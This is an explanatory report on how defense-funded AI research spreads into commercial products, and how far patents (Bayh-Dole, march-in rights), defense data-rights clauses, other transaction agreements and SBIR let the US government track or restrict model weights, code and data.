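# How publicly funded defense AI spreads into commercial products, and what that does to control

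## What defense-funded AI is and what it means to control it

Defense-funded AI is artificial intelligence that comes from research a government funds through its military and intelligence agencies. In the United States, universities and private companies do most of this research, and the results often end up in civilian products. DARPA, the best known of these agencies, counts the internet, automated voice recognition and GPS receivers small enough for consumer devices among the civilian results of its programs. Diffusion is the movement of a capability from the government program that funded it to other holders, by any route, intended or not. AI diffuses readily because much of it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military (or harmful) uses. A program that picks out trucks in drone footage for an army can also count trucks for a port.

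Governments usually want defense AI to spread to some extent. DARPA, for example, runs an Embedded Entrepreneur Initiative to move its technologies into commercial markets. A civilian market gives a supplier more customers and a reason to keep improving the product. But governments also want to keep dangerous capabilities away from adversaries and criminals, who can buy or steal what a company sells. How well a government can do both depends on what it has transferred and who received it.

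### Who pays and who does the work

The US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, is the largest funder. It accounted for half of all federal research and development in fiscal year 2024, which began in October 2023, or $97.9 billion out of $194.2 billion, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal R&D Obligations Increased 4.4% in FY 2024*. Only a small part of that money goes to AI, and it passes through several agencies with different practices.

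The United States created DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. The agency has no laboratories of its own. Its program managers define problems and pay outside teams to work on them. Other organizations then turn the results into products or equipment. The administration requested $5.0 billion for the agency for fiscal 2027.

The armed services have their own research offices, which give much of their money to universities. The Office of Naval Research, set up in 1946, was the first permanent federal agency for funding basic research by civilians, according to its *Naval Research Reviews* (1986). The Army Research Office, founded in 1951, chooses among competing proposals from universities, nonprofits and companies. The Air Force's counterpart is the Air Force Office of Scientific Research.

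The intelligence agencies also have a research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). It does not deploy technology itself and passes its results to the agencies for operational use. But much of the work is public, and IARPA credits its programs on speech and language technology with more than 650 publications.

In fiscal 2025 the Defense Department committed about $3.0 billion to basic research in all fields. Universities received about 45 percent, businesses about 35 percent, and the government's own labs and offices around 11 percent, according to early figures in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Preliminary federal obligations for basic research, by agency and performer*. The Army and Navy each sent more than half of their basic research money to universities, while the Air Force sent half of its money to businesses. DARPA also paid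 businesses more than universities. Who receives the money matters for control because professors normally want to publish their results, while companies normally want to keep and sell theirs.

### From basic research to prototypes

The Defense Department sorts its research budget into categories by how close the work is to being used. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2022) reproduces the official definitions of these categories, and software that recognizes vehicles in drone video can illustrate them.

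Basic research seeks knowledge "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". A grant at this stage might pay a mathematician to study why image-recognition programs fail on pictures unlike those they were trained on. Applied research looks for the means to meet a recognized need, such as a method that can recognize small, blurred vehicles from above. During advanced technology development, the next stage, a team might install the software on a drone's onboard computer and fly it over a test range to prove that it can work. The team does not yet have to produce equipment for troops. At the prototype stage, engineers test the whole system in conditions close to those of real operations.

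Most of the money goes to late-stage development, and the gap between late-stage and early-stage funding is widening. For fiscal 2027, the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), its line-by-line research budget, lists requests of $2.1 billion for basic research, $6.1 billion for applied research, $17.4 billion for advanced technology development and $103.8 billion for prototypes. In fiscal 2026, basic research had $2.4 billion and prototypes had $42.4 billion. The Army's three budget lines named for AI and machine learning research, worth $68 million together in fiscal 2026, have no money in the 2027 request, though the Army may have moved the work to other lines.

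More than half of the prototype request is for a single organization, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, whose budget line rises from $226 million to $54.6 billion. All but $1 billion of that is mandatory funding, which the department asked Congress to provide through a reconciliation bill, separate from the regular defense budget (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The new drone money also may not pay for much research in the ordinary sense. An official quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) put the request for drones and counter-drone systems at $70 billion and said all of it was going into existing systems and technologies.

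Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the funding at any stage goes to AI. In *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, an analysis from around 2020, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that estimates depended on the definitions used. Three large programs accounted for about 80 percent of the funding for basic AI research, but their totals included projects unrelated to AI. A state can therefore lose track of a capability before anyone outside receives it, because its accounts do not separate AI from other work.

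### The six things that can move

Six different things can leave a defense program, together or separately, so "the technology" is too loose a term for them. They differ in how easily others can copy them and in whether anyone can take them back.

| What moves | In the drone example | Cost of copying | Can anyone take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | A method for recognizing vehicles from above | None, once public | No |
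| Patents | The legal right to stop others from using that method | Anyone can read the text, but copying it confers no right | Yes: a license can end |
| Code | The programs that train and run the model | Almost none | The permission, but not the copies |
| Data | Drone footage with every vehicle labeled | Almost none | Only if outsiders never received a copy |
| Model weights | The learned numbers that make up the trained model | Almost none | Only if outsiders never received a copy |
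| Know-how | The engineers' experience of what works | High: people must move or teach | No |

Patents differ from everything else in the table because the inventor has to publish the invention in order to own it. The idea spreads, but the owner keeps the right to use it. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, that owner is usually the university or company that did the work. A patent therefore restrains competitors who fear a lawsuit, but it does little to stop a foreign military that has no such fear.

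Control over a model's weights or data depends largely on whether the recipient gets a copy or only access. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, alter it and pass it on. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send in questions through a programming interface, or API, which it can shut off. Both practices are common. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers 95 notable AI models from 2025. Developers offered 45 of them through an API, and the next most common choice was to publish the weights with no restrictions on use. Similarly, a government can let a company train models on its data inside a data enclave, a secure computing site from which the company cannot copy the data out.

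People tend to underrate know-how because it spreads slowly. A company that obtains the weights of the drone model can use it right away. But to build a better one for a new camera or a different climate, it will probably need people who know how the first team chose its footage and which approaches failed. Those people can change employers, and no government can take back what they have learned.

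### Control as four separate powers

Control over a capability consists of four powers: to know who holds it, to set conditions on its use, to stop further transfer, and to withdraw it. A state can hold any one of these powers without the others, so its control can be partial.

Suppose the Army pays a company to train the drone model and lets the company sell it commercially. The contract's only requirement is that the company report every buyer to the Army and that every buyer report anyone it passes the model to. The company sells copies of the weights to a mapping firm and to a foreign drone maker, and all three report as required. The Army now knows exactly who holds the model, but it has lost the other three powers. It cannot stop the drone maker from mounting the model on an armed aircraft, because the contract set no conditions on use. It also cannot block a resale to a third country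 or delete the copies.

In this case, even the power to know who has copies would not last long, because one stolen copy or one buyer who stops reporting would make the Army's list wrong. Conditions on use have a similar weakness, since a state can hardly enforce them against holders it cannot identify.

If the company had sold access through its own servers, it could still have cut off the drone maker, but the Army could have insisted on this only if its contract gave it the right. Control is possible only if the technical arrangements allow it, and contracts and law then determine who exercises it. For the most advanced AI, that is now usually a private company.

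### Private money at the frontier

DARPA, then called ARPA, and other federal agencies turned scattered research projects into the recognized field of artificial intelligence, according to *The AI bubble in Defense*, a November 2025 Nextgov commentary. The first practical artificial neural network, Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, came out of image-recognition work that defense agencies funded in the hope of detecting targets automatically. However, the commentary credits private companies with the most important advances of the past fifteen years or so.

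Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6 percent, and universities on their own produced one, by Stanford HAI's count. The count covers who built each model, which can differ from who paid for the ideas behind it. Private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025, as Quartz reported from the Stanford survey. That is about twice what the Defense Department spent on research, development and testing of every kind in fiscal 2025, although private investment also pays for a great deal besides research. China's private total was $12.4 billion, but this leaves out state-backed investment funds, which have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000.

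Capability therefore also flows from companies to the military. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the department relies more and more on technology that companies develop for commercial markets. The department has signed contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which all make large language models. IARPA's director told ExecutiveGov that the agency also wants to use commercial innovation. The budget request for 2027 includes $46 billion for what MeriTalk describes as a multi-year effort to build a "sovereign AI arsenal". Even if Congress granted all of it, that would be less than a sixth of what private investors put into American AI in 2025.

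A government that buys access to a company's model starts from a weaker position than one that paid for its development. The company already has the weights, the code and the staff, and it can propose its own conditions, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

### What still flows out of defense programs

Defense funding still matters for commercial AI. It now pays for few of the largest models, but it supports work that companies have less reason to do or cannot do.

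Some of that work is on methods. In 2026 DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of university science, announced a joint program of foundational research. DARPA's *AI Forge* covers ways to understand what happens inside AI models, keep more capable systems under their operators' control, and make models withstand deliberate attack. Both agencies expect the results to speed AI adoption in industry as well as government. The NSF says they plan to revise the list of research problems every six months, which suggests how quickly commercial models change what is worth studying. DARPA also offers prizes of up to $10 million in open contests. Such contests have produced software that finds and repairs security flaws in other programs.

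Autonomy, the ability of a machine to act without step-by-step human direction, is tied even more closely to defense money. CSET found that more than two-thirds of the department's funding for AI-related science and technology also funded autonomy, much of it for unmanned vehicles. *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* (Bonvillian, Van Atta and Windham, 2019) lists self-driving cars and unmanned aircraft among the technologies that DARPA helped bring into civilian life. The navigation software in such machines has civilian uses, such as farming and delivery, but it can also guide a weapon.

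Money alone cannot get a company some of the data that governments hold. Armed forces and intelligence agencies collect drone footage, satellite images and records of cyberattacks that no private firm could lawfully or safely gather itself. A developer that trains a model on this data may carry part of the data's value into a commercial product, even without keeping a copy.

Defense programs also deliberately train people. When the Air Force, Army and Navy research offices made a round of awards for university research equipment, the official in charge of basic research said in a Department of Defense announcement that the money "nurtures the development of the next STEM workforce". Many of the students who use that equipment will later take what they learned at the government's expense to jobs at companies.

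## Patents and licenses

The owner of a patent can usually stop others from making, using or selling the invention until 20 years after the application was filed. Before 1980, many federal agencies kept the patents on inventions they had paid for, and companies licensed few of them. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, other nonprofits and small businesses own their "subject inventions", which are those they conceive or first make work under a federal funding agreement. In 1983 a presidential memorandum told agencies to offer large companies similar terms.

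In its *FedInvent DOD 2025 Analysis*, FedInvent, a newsletter that tracks taxpayer-funded inventions, counted 1,820 defense-funded patents granted in 2025. DARPA helped fund 308 of them.

An agency that pays for an invention keeps some rights in it. It can use them to widen access, either by using the invention itself or by requiring the owner to license it to others, but not to forbid a dangerous use. The Bayh-Dole Act comes closest to giving agencies a veto in its exceptions, which let an agency own the patent itself.

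### From a Navy grant to a startup

Suppose a university laboratory with a Navy grant devises a method for recognizing vehicles in hazy drone video. Once the inventor tells the university, it has two months to tell the Navy, according to the law firm WSGR. If the university is late, the government can take ownership of the invention. The Navy also relies on this disclosure to learn that the method exists, so it depends on the university to notice that it has something to report.

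The university then has up to two years to state in writing that it will keep title. If it does, the Navy receives a license that is "nonexclusive, nontransferrable, irrevocable, paid-up" under the U.S. Code's *Disposition of rights*. The Navy can use the method anywhere in the world, or hire a contractor to use it on the Navy's behalf, without paying royalties, and the university cannot cancel the license. But the license covers only the patented method, and the Navy's rights to the laboratory's code or trained model depend on other contract terms.

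The military would have access even without this license. Under a separate law, when a contractor uses a patented invention for the government and with its consent, the patent owner cannot get a court to stop the work and can only sue the government for compensation. According to the law firm Steptoe, a federal appeals court applied this rule in February 2026 to protect a maker of autonomous aircraft, even for marketing demonstrations at industry conferences.

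To keep its title, the university must also apply for a patent in time, which in the United States means within a year of first publishing the method. The application must state that the government supported the work and has certain rights in the invention. Outsiders use these statements to trace public money, but some owners omit them or leave them incomplete. Despite these gaps, FedInvent linked 51 of the 2025 patents to defense contracts, and the owners included all ten of the largest defense contractors.

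The university then grants a startup an exclusive license. It would normally need the Navy's approval to transfer the patent itself, but it does not need approval to license it, even though an exclusive license can give the startup most of the rights an owner would have. The university must share its royalties with the inventor and spend the rest on research or education. The Navy can require regular reports on how the startup is using the invention or trying to use it, but these reports do not cover anyone who copied the method without permission.

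Under Bayh-Dole, a company can hold the exclusive right to use or sell the invention in the United States only if it agrees to manufacture the products substantially in the country, unless the agency waives the requirement. The rule suits a camera better than a computer program, which isn't made in a factory. It also doesn't restrict who buys the products, so Bayh-Dole alone wouldn't stop the startup from building every unit in Ohio and selling them all to a foreign drone maker.

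### March-in rights

Suppose that the foreign drone maker puts the method on armed aircraft, and the Navy wants to stop it. The strongest right the Navy has kept is to march in, which means making the patent's owner or exclusive licensee grant a license to someone else. If they refuse, the Navy can grant the license itself. The U.S. Code's *March-in rights* allows this on four grounds:

1. The owner "has not taken, or is not expected to take within a reasonable time", effective steps to put the invention to practical use.
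2. The agency has to act "to alleviate health or safety needs which are not reasonably satisfied" by the owner or its licensees.
3. The agency has to act "to meet requirements for public use specified by Federal regulations", and the owner or its licensees are not reasonably meeting them.
4. The agency has to act "because the agreement required by section 204 has not been obtained or waived", or because an exclusive licensee has broken that agreement. Section 204 contains the US manufacturing preference.

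None of the grounds covers a dangerous customer. The second comes closest, but it covers a need the owner is failing to meet, as when a company makes too little of a medicine. Whichever ground the Navy chose, the foreign drone maker would keep its product, and a second company would get a license to make one.

A lawyer could look for a way around this. The act's opening section lists protecting the public against "nonuse or unreasonable use" of inventions among its aims, and arming a hostile force seems to be an unreasonable use. The march-in provision also allows exclusive licenses. In theory, the Navy could demand one for a trusted company, covering all use on armed aircraft, and that company could then sue anyone else who used the method that way.

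But the Navy would still need one of the four grounds, and the owner could challenge the decision in the Court of Federal Claims. A decision based on the first or third ground would not take effect until the appeals ended. Even if the Navy won, it could do little about aircraft built and flown abroad.

*Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Paul Dabbar and Ted Garrish suggested using march-in rights to keep Chinese entities from illegally appropriating federally funded discoveries. They made the suggestion before joining the second Trump administration, where Dabbar is now deputy secretary of commerce and Garrish is an assistant secretary for nuclear energy. The idea seems unlikely to work, because a company that takes an invention illegally has no license to lose, and licensing the invention to somebody else does not take it back. At most, a march-in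 could help an American competitor reach the market.

### When an agency can keep the patent

The act's exceptions are a more serious challenge to the claim that Bayh-Dole can only widen access. If a recipient has no place of business in the United States or is controlled by a foreign government, an agency can write into the funding agreement that the recipient will not automatically own its inventions. The agency can do the same in "exceptional circumstances" where a restriction would better serve the act's objectives, or when an intelligence authority finds a restriction necessary to protect the security of its activities. Another exception covers Energy Department facilities that work on naval nuclear propulsion or weapons.

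If the Navy had used one of these exceptions to keep title, it would own the haze method and could refuse to license it, or license it for mapping and farming but not for weapons. The Navy could then set conditions and refuse further transfers, at least among people who respect patents. The claim therefore holds for the rights an agency keeps after a university has taken title, but it is too strong for the act as a whole.

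An agency can easily miss its chance to restrict ownership, because it has to do so in the funding agreement, before the invention exists. A program manager who pays for basic research on blurred images may not be thinking about weapons. An agency that cites exceptional circumstances must also send the Commerce Department a written analysis within 30 days of the award, and the recipient can appeal.

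The agency has to show in its analysis that the restriction serves the act's objectives, which are mainly to get inventions into use. The Department of Energy also describes the exception as a way to serve those objectives. In 2021 it used the exception to impose stricter US manufacturing requirements across its science and energy programs. An agency can therefore attach new conditions to a whole field of research at once, although the department's purpose was to support domestic industry.

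Only the intelligence exception is based on security. Agencies that use it do not have to file their reasons with the Commerce Department, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often it is used. It protects intelligence activities, so it does not cover most inventions that could hurt someone. To keep an invention secret, the government needs more than ownership of the patent. It must classify the invention or impose a secrecy order, which forbids the inventor to disclose what the patent application contains.

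Agencies do not seem to use the exception for foreign recipients whenever they could. FedInvent found ten defense-funded patents from 2025 owned by foreign universities. Canadian universities own four, British universities three, an Israeli university two and an Australian university one. All four countries are close partners of the United States, which may be why the agencies saw no need to keep title.

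### No march-in since 1980

No agency has used its march-in rights, according to *Intellectual Property* (February 2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Agencies have received about a dozen requests to do so since 1980 and declined them all. Most concerned the price of drugs or other medical technology.

Price has dominated the policy debate too. In December 2023 the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed letting agencies consider a product's price when deciding whether to march in. The proposal received 51,762 comments, about 91 percent of them in favor. Every university that commented opposed it, and opponents warned that it would make it harder for universities to license inventions and for companies to attract investment. Two years later, the agencies involved still had not agreed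 on a final version.

March-in rights can influence people who fear them even though the government has never used them, and the universities' objections suggest that they take these rights seriously. But the universities and their licensees fear that the government will license a competitor, and that fear gives a startup no reason to turn away a dangerous customer.

In August 2025 the Commerce Department threatened to break with this record. Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard's president that the university had failed "to live up to its obligations to the American taxpayer", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025). Lutnick questioned whether Harvard had disclosed inventions on time, respected the preference for US industry and put its inventions to practical use. He gave Harvard until September 5 to list its federally funded patents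 and prove it had complied with the law.

In the letter, Commerce threatened to license Harvard's patents to third parties and to take title to inventions that Harvard had failed to disclose or claim in time, as MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause* explains. The second threat matters more for control because an owner can exclude others from using an invention. But an agency could restrain a dangerous invention this way only if its owner had missed a deadline.

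Commerce's march-in threat is also weak because only the agency that funded an invention can march in on it. By FedInvent's count, Harvard received 56 patents from defense funding in 2025, and the march-in rights over those belong to the defense agencies that funded them. Lisa Ouellette, a law professor at Stanford, told Higher Ed Dive that the administration had offered "no articulation of any legal theory" and that its motivation seemed clearly political. Money may have been another motive. According to Zhang, Lutnick told Axios the following month that taxpayers should receive half the profit from university patents. NIST then issued a call for research proposals under which recipients may have to share revenue with Commerce.

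By the time of GAO's report, six months after the letter, the Harvard review had not led to a march-in.

### Inventions the government owns

The Defense Department also has 216 laboratories of its own, and the government generally owns what their staff invent. If engineers at an Air Force laboratory had devised the haze method, the laboratory could choose its licensees and negotiate fees, performance milestones and the field of use (the purposes for which a licensee may use the invention). *Making Effective Use Of DOD's 'Patent Holiday' Program* (Nathanson and Phero, 2026) describes such terms as usual in federal licensing. Before granting an exclusive license, the laboratory would normally publish a notice and give others at least 15 days to object. It could end the license if the company broke the terms.

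A laboratory can also work with a company under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, which JD Supra lists among the department's key transfer mechanisms. Both may contribute staff, equipment, facilities and existing inventions, but only the company may contribute money. They agree on patent rights in advance. If the laboratory's staff invent something during the project, the company can choose an exclusive license in an agreed field, and the government keeps a free license for its own use.

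A mapping company that helped to develop the haze method might therefore receive exclusive rights for civilian mapping, while the laboratory kept the rights for everything else. The government also keeps a power over the company's license that is much like march-in. The grounds are again unmet health or safety needs, public-use requirements and a failure to manufacture in the United States.

A laboratory that owns a patent has more control than an agency that only funded the invention, because the laboratory can refuse a license or limit it from the start. But in recent years the Defense Department has mainly complained that too few of its inventions leave the laboratories.

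### The Defense Patent Holiday

On January 22, 2026, the department began offering companies free licenses to selected patents through a pilot program called the Defense Patent Holiday. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO offers industry free use of 400 patents from gov't labs* quotes Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, as saying at the launch that companies did not know where to find the laboratories' inventions because "they're all over the place". It also reports that Michael's staff used AI to help choose the first 400 or so patents from thousands of candidates.

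The list later grew to more than 500 patents. Most of the first batch covered explosives and propellants, materials, microelectronics or munitions, while others covered subjects such as autonomy. One of the drone patents Steptoe found in the portfolio covers a system for releasing small drones from larger ones in flight.

Each license lasts up to two years and is nonexclusive, so several companies can test the same invention. It covers only internal research and development. A company that wants to sell a product has to negotiate a paid license or win a procurement contract. The department knows who its licensees are during the trial, and their permission ends automatically when the license expires.

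None of this restrains someone who only reads the patent. Information in a published patent is exempt from US export controls, as Nathanson and Phero point out, although the exemption may not cover source code, implementation details or unpublished improvements.

Screening also applies only to companies that ask for permission. An applicant selects a patent and describes how it would commercialize the invention, and government lawyers then take a few months to review the application, according to Volpe Koenig's *Patents, Defense and Startups*. The Air Force steers companies toward nonprofit intermediaries, and signing an agreement with one also lets the service check whether the company is a security risk, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Patent Holiday Offers Businesses Inventions For Free*.

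This check probably matters most for know-how. The Air Force laboratory had teams ready to help licensees of 25 featured patents develop prototypes and plan production, and a company cannot get that help by reading the patent.

Companies were slow to take up the offer. In May 2026 Joseph Jewell, the assistant secretary for science and technology, said companies had licensed nine patents, including some on marine batteries and drone architectures. Another 52 applications were at various stages, according to DefenseScoop's *New S&T chief supplies update on DOD's pilot program*. MeriTalk reported a total of 14 licenses, with 36 applications pending and 145 more in progress. These figures do not separate AI from other fields.

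Applications closed on July 22. According to Newsroom America, the department included the program in an October 8 announcement of new science initiatives, which suggests that the program will continue. Jewell had already said that the next round would be broader.

### Why patents capture little of modern AI

GAO notes that computing is one of the fields in which federally funded research leads to many patents. But patents cover only a small part of what makes a modern AI system valuable. Training data and model weights are not legally inventions, and companies protect them mainly through secrecy and contracts.

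Patent law also excludes some AI methods, because US courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, including mathematical ones. In April 2025 a federal appeals court held, in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, that merely applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable. The haze method might qualify if the laboratory had changed how the model learns, but probably not if it had trained a standard model on hazy pictures. Later in 2025 the patent office became more open to patents on improved training methods, but the courts can still strike them down.

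Even a valid patent can be hard to enforce, because companies train their models on their own servers, where a patent owner cannot see which methods they use. Owners of important patents also do not always try to exclude others. Google has a US patent on the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have built their businesses on transformers.

The patent on PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, came from publicly funded research and mattered commercially. Larry Page developed the method as a graduate student at Stanford. The university took ownership of the patent and licensed it exclusively to Google in return for shares, which it later sold for about $336 million.

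PageRank has an indirect connection to defense funding. The patent's funding statement refers only to a grant from the National Science Foundation, but DARPA and NASA also helped fund the digital library project that the grant supported. A count of defense-funded patents based on such statements would therefore leave PageRank out.

A competitor could read in Stanford's patent how PageRank worked, but it still lacked Google's index of the web, its code and its engineers.

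## Who owns software and models built under defense contracts

Patents don't cover most of the code and data in an AI system, so a government's rights to that code and data depend mainly on its contracts. A company that writes software for the Defense Department normally owns it and licenses it to the government. The scope of the license depends largely on who paid for the development. The current rules are in the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, which took effect on February 1, 2026.

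### The ladder of rights

The government receives one of four standard sets of rights to software that a company does not already sell to the public. One set applies to awards under the Small Business Innovation Research program (SBIR), which pays small firms to develop new technology.

| Rights | When the government gets them | How long they last | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | It paid for all the development | No end date | Anything, including publishing the software or letting other companies sell it |
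| Government purpose | It and the contractor both paid | Usually five years from signing, then unlimited rights | Use the software in any agency, and share it with outsiders for government work only |
| Restricted | The contractor paid for everything | No end date | Run it on one computer at a time, and share it only for tasks such as emergency repairs |
| SBIR | A small firm developed it under an SBIR award | 20 years from the award, then government purpose rights | Roughly the same as under restricted rights |

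The contractor may still sell the software at every level, because under the standard clause, *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), it keeps every right it has not granted to the government. The levels differ in how much competition the contractor may face. If the government has unlimited rights, it can give the code to a rival, which can then sell it. If the government has government purpose rights, the rival can use the code only for government work until the five years run out, unless the two sides agree on a different period.

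Government purposes are broad. They include competitive bidding, so an agency can give one company's code to others that want to bid on the next contract. They also include transfers to foreign governments, so the United States can share the software with an ally.

Who paid is partly an accounting question, because costs that a company charges to overhead count as private expense even though its government contracts may reimburse some of that overhead. A contractor can also lose rights by failing to put a restrictive label on software it delivers. Officials may then presume that they can release the software freely, and the contractor has six months to ask for a correction.

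When a company already offers software to the public, the department normally buys it under the company's usual commercial license. Officials must also presume that the company developed a commercial product with its own money, and they need specific evidence to challenge that presumption.

### A model with two funders

Suppose the drone model costs $10 million to develop. The Army pays $6 million under a contract signed on March 1, 2026, and the company developing the model pays the other $4 million. If nobody can separate what each side paid for, the Army gets government purpose rights in all of the software, just as it would if it had paid 5 percent or 95 percent. But officials are supposed to trace the money to the smallest part of the software they practicably can, so the result depends on what each side's money bought.

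Say the company spent $2 million of its own money on the training code, and the Army paid it $3 million to film vehicles and label the footage. Training cost another $5 million, of which the Army paid $3 million and the company paid $2 million.

The Army then has restricted rights in the training code. It can run the code and keep backups, but it cannot give it to a rival company to train the next version. The company can use the code in other products, license it or sell it.

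The footage is a database, which the rules treat separately from software. Law360's *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* explains that a database can count as technical data. The Army paid for all the footage, so it would have unlimited rights and could publish it or let other companies train on it. The company could also sell copies or train a commercial model on the footage, unless another part of the contract forbade this.

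The rules do not mention model weights. They define software to include algorithms, formulas and related material that would allow someone to recreate a program. Weights might fit that description, but a file of weights is also a collection of numbers for a computer to process, which seems more like a database.

In this example, the Army would probably get the same rights either way, because both sides paid for the training. Until March 1, 2031, it could use the weights in any agency and give them to other contractors for government work. After that, it could let a rival sell the model to ports. These rules wouldn't stop the company from selling the weights to ports, mapping firms or a foreign drone maker from the first day.

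The classification would matter more if the company had paid for all of the training. If the weights were software, the Army could run them on only one computer at a time unless the contract allowed more. If they were technical data, the Army could use them throughout the government.

The hardest cases involve a company that fine-tunes a commercial model, or trains it further, at the government's expense. Fine-tuning can change numbers throughout the model, so nobody can identify which part the government paid for. Engineers can sometimes keep the changes in a separate file, which would make it easier to defend a division between the original model and the government-funded work.

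*Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (National Law Review, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Bradley, describes two risks for companies. If a company uses the same base model for commercial and government work, the government may claim broad rights in it because the funding looks mixed. The government may also claim that the company developed the fine-tuned weights under the contract, even if the base model was entirely commercial. The lawyers find that regulations don't clearly resolve either claim.

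The Army also needs a copy of the weights to use its rights. Defense policy is to acquire only the software and data that an agency needs, and each contract has to list what the company must deliver. If the contract calls only for access through the company's servers, the Army may have broad rights in weights that it does not possess. The contract can reserve the Army's right to order software created under it until three years after the Army accepts the last of the other items, but an official who did not expect to need the weights may have left that term out.

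### Whom the contractor may sell to

The standard rights clauses do not limit whom the contractor may sell to, and they do not require it to report its customers or put conditions on how they use the software. Export rules can block some foreign sales, and other contract terms can restrict classified or sensitive information, but a company selling unclassified model weights to an American buyer would often face neither.

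The department's detailed system for controlling who receives software protects the contractor that owns it. Before an agency shares restricted software with an outside company, that company normally has to sign an agreement or accept similar terms in its own contract. Under the standard agreement, the company may use the software only for the stated work and must destroy all copies within 30 days of the agreement's end date. The owner can sue if the company breaks these terms.

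The Army could ask for similar promises from the contractor's own customers. It would then know who held the drone model and could forbid them to pass it on, although a promise to destroy copies would be hard to verify. The standard clauses don't include these promises. They secure the government's own use of what it paid for. Unlimited rights can even speed up the software's spread, because they let the government give it to more companies.

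### Negotiating the terms from scratch

The department can avoid the standard clauses by using an other transaction agreement, a type of contract that is exempt from most procurement rules. Congress let DARPA use these agreements for research in 1989 and later extended their use to the rest of the department and to prototypes and production. According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), the parties can start with a "blank sheet of paper" when negotiating terms.

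This freedom extends to intellectual property. JD Supra's *Other Transaction Agreement* lists the Bayh-Dole Act and the statutes on technical data among the laws that do not apply to these agreements. The parties could therefore agree that the Army receives the weights, the company keeps the training code private, and neither transfers the model to certain buyers.

Companies often want to reduce the government's rights. NSTXL, which manages groups of companies that compete for these agreements, gave four examples of changes to the usual patent terms that favor the company in its *Contract Negotiations and Common Terms Conditions* (2019). A company could keep an invention as a trade secret, limit the government's license to one agency or to weapon systems, remove or weaken march-in rights, or exclude inventions that it conceived before the agreement but first made work under it.

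Other transactions are now a major way to buy military technology. By GAO's count, the Defense Department committed $1.8 billion through them in fiscal 2016 and more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024. According to GovSpend's *Other Transactions (OTs)*, the total for defense agencies was $17.9 billion in fiscal 2025, including $1.2 billion for DARPA, more than three times DARPA's 2021 amount. In March 2025 the defense secretary made these agreements the default for software development.

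Only a small part of the money spent through other transactions goes to AI and machine learning. That spending peaked at $1.3 billion in fiscal 2023 and has since declined, according to GovWin's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026). But the number of agreements for information technology of all kinds rose from 2,125 to 2,797 between 2023 and 2025. Many of these agreements are small, and officials can negotiate different terms for each.

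The department does not always have a clear record of who does the work. About half of its prototype money from 2021 to 2024 went through consortia, which are groups of companies and universities whose manager passes awards on to members. GAO checked 2,431 records from 2023 and 2024 and found that 395 named the manager instead of the member doing the work. Contracting officials may know the member's name, but the department cannot easily search for it. This makes it harder to know who holds a capability, even before the first commercial sale.

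### Small-business awards

SBIR lets small firms build a product with public money and keep control of the software. Congress created the program in 1982. Agencies that spend at least $100 million a year on outside research must set aside 3.2 percent of that money for SBIR. SBIR and a smaller program for firms that work with research institutions have put more than $81 billion into over 34,000 small businesses, according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026).

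A firm typically tests an idea in Phase I and builds a prototype in Phase II. In Phase III, an agency or a commercial customer can buy the result with other money. The special data rights cover software and technical data from defense contracts in all three phases, so a small firm can worry less about which category its weights belong to.

These rights can leave a small firm better off than a large contractor that invested its own money. If the Army paid the full $10 million for the drone model under an SBIR contract signed on March 1, 2026, it would have to protect the software until 2046, whereas an ordinary contract would give it unlimited rights from the start. Officials also cannot bargain for a special license when negotiating an SBIR award. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2024), the department removed wording that could have suggested otherwise.

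The Army can therefore pay for a startup's first product without gaining the right to give the code to a larger competitor. The startup can then show investors a working prototype that it still owns. Anduril, which makes autonomous aircraft and other weapons, was among the ten largest winners of SBIR awards and received $375 million through other transactions in fiscal 2025, according to GovSpend.

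Chowdhury, Link and van Hasselt (2022), in *Public support for research in artificial intelligence*, studied defense SBIR projects from fiscal 2015 onward, identifying AI projects by searching abstracts for key terms. After accounting for firm size and year, they found that awards for AI projects were 7.6 percent larger on average. AI projects were also more common in states with leading university AI programs. Smaller firms seemed more likely to work on AI, but this result weakened under a different definition of an AI project.

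These results are consistent with SBIR helping to turn university research into companies. However, the study describes the projects the department funded, so it cannot show how many of the firms later sold AI products or whether they would have done so without the awards.

The program lapsed on September 30, 2025, while Congress debated changes to it. President Trump signed a law on April 13, 2026, that extends it until September 30, 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026).

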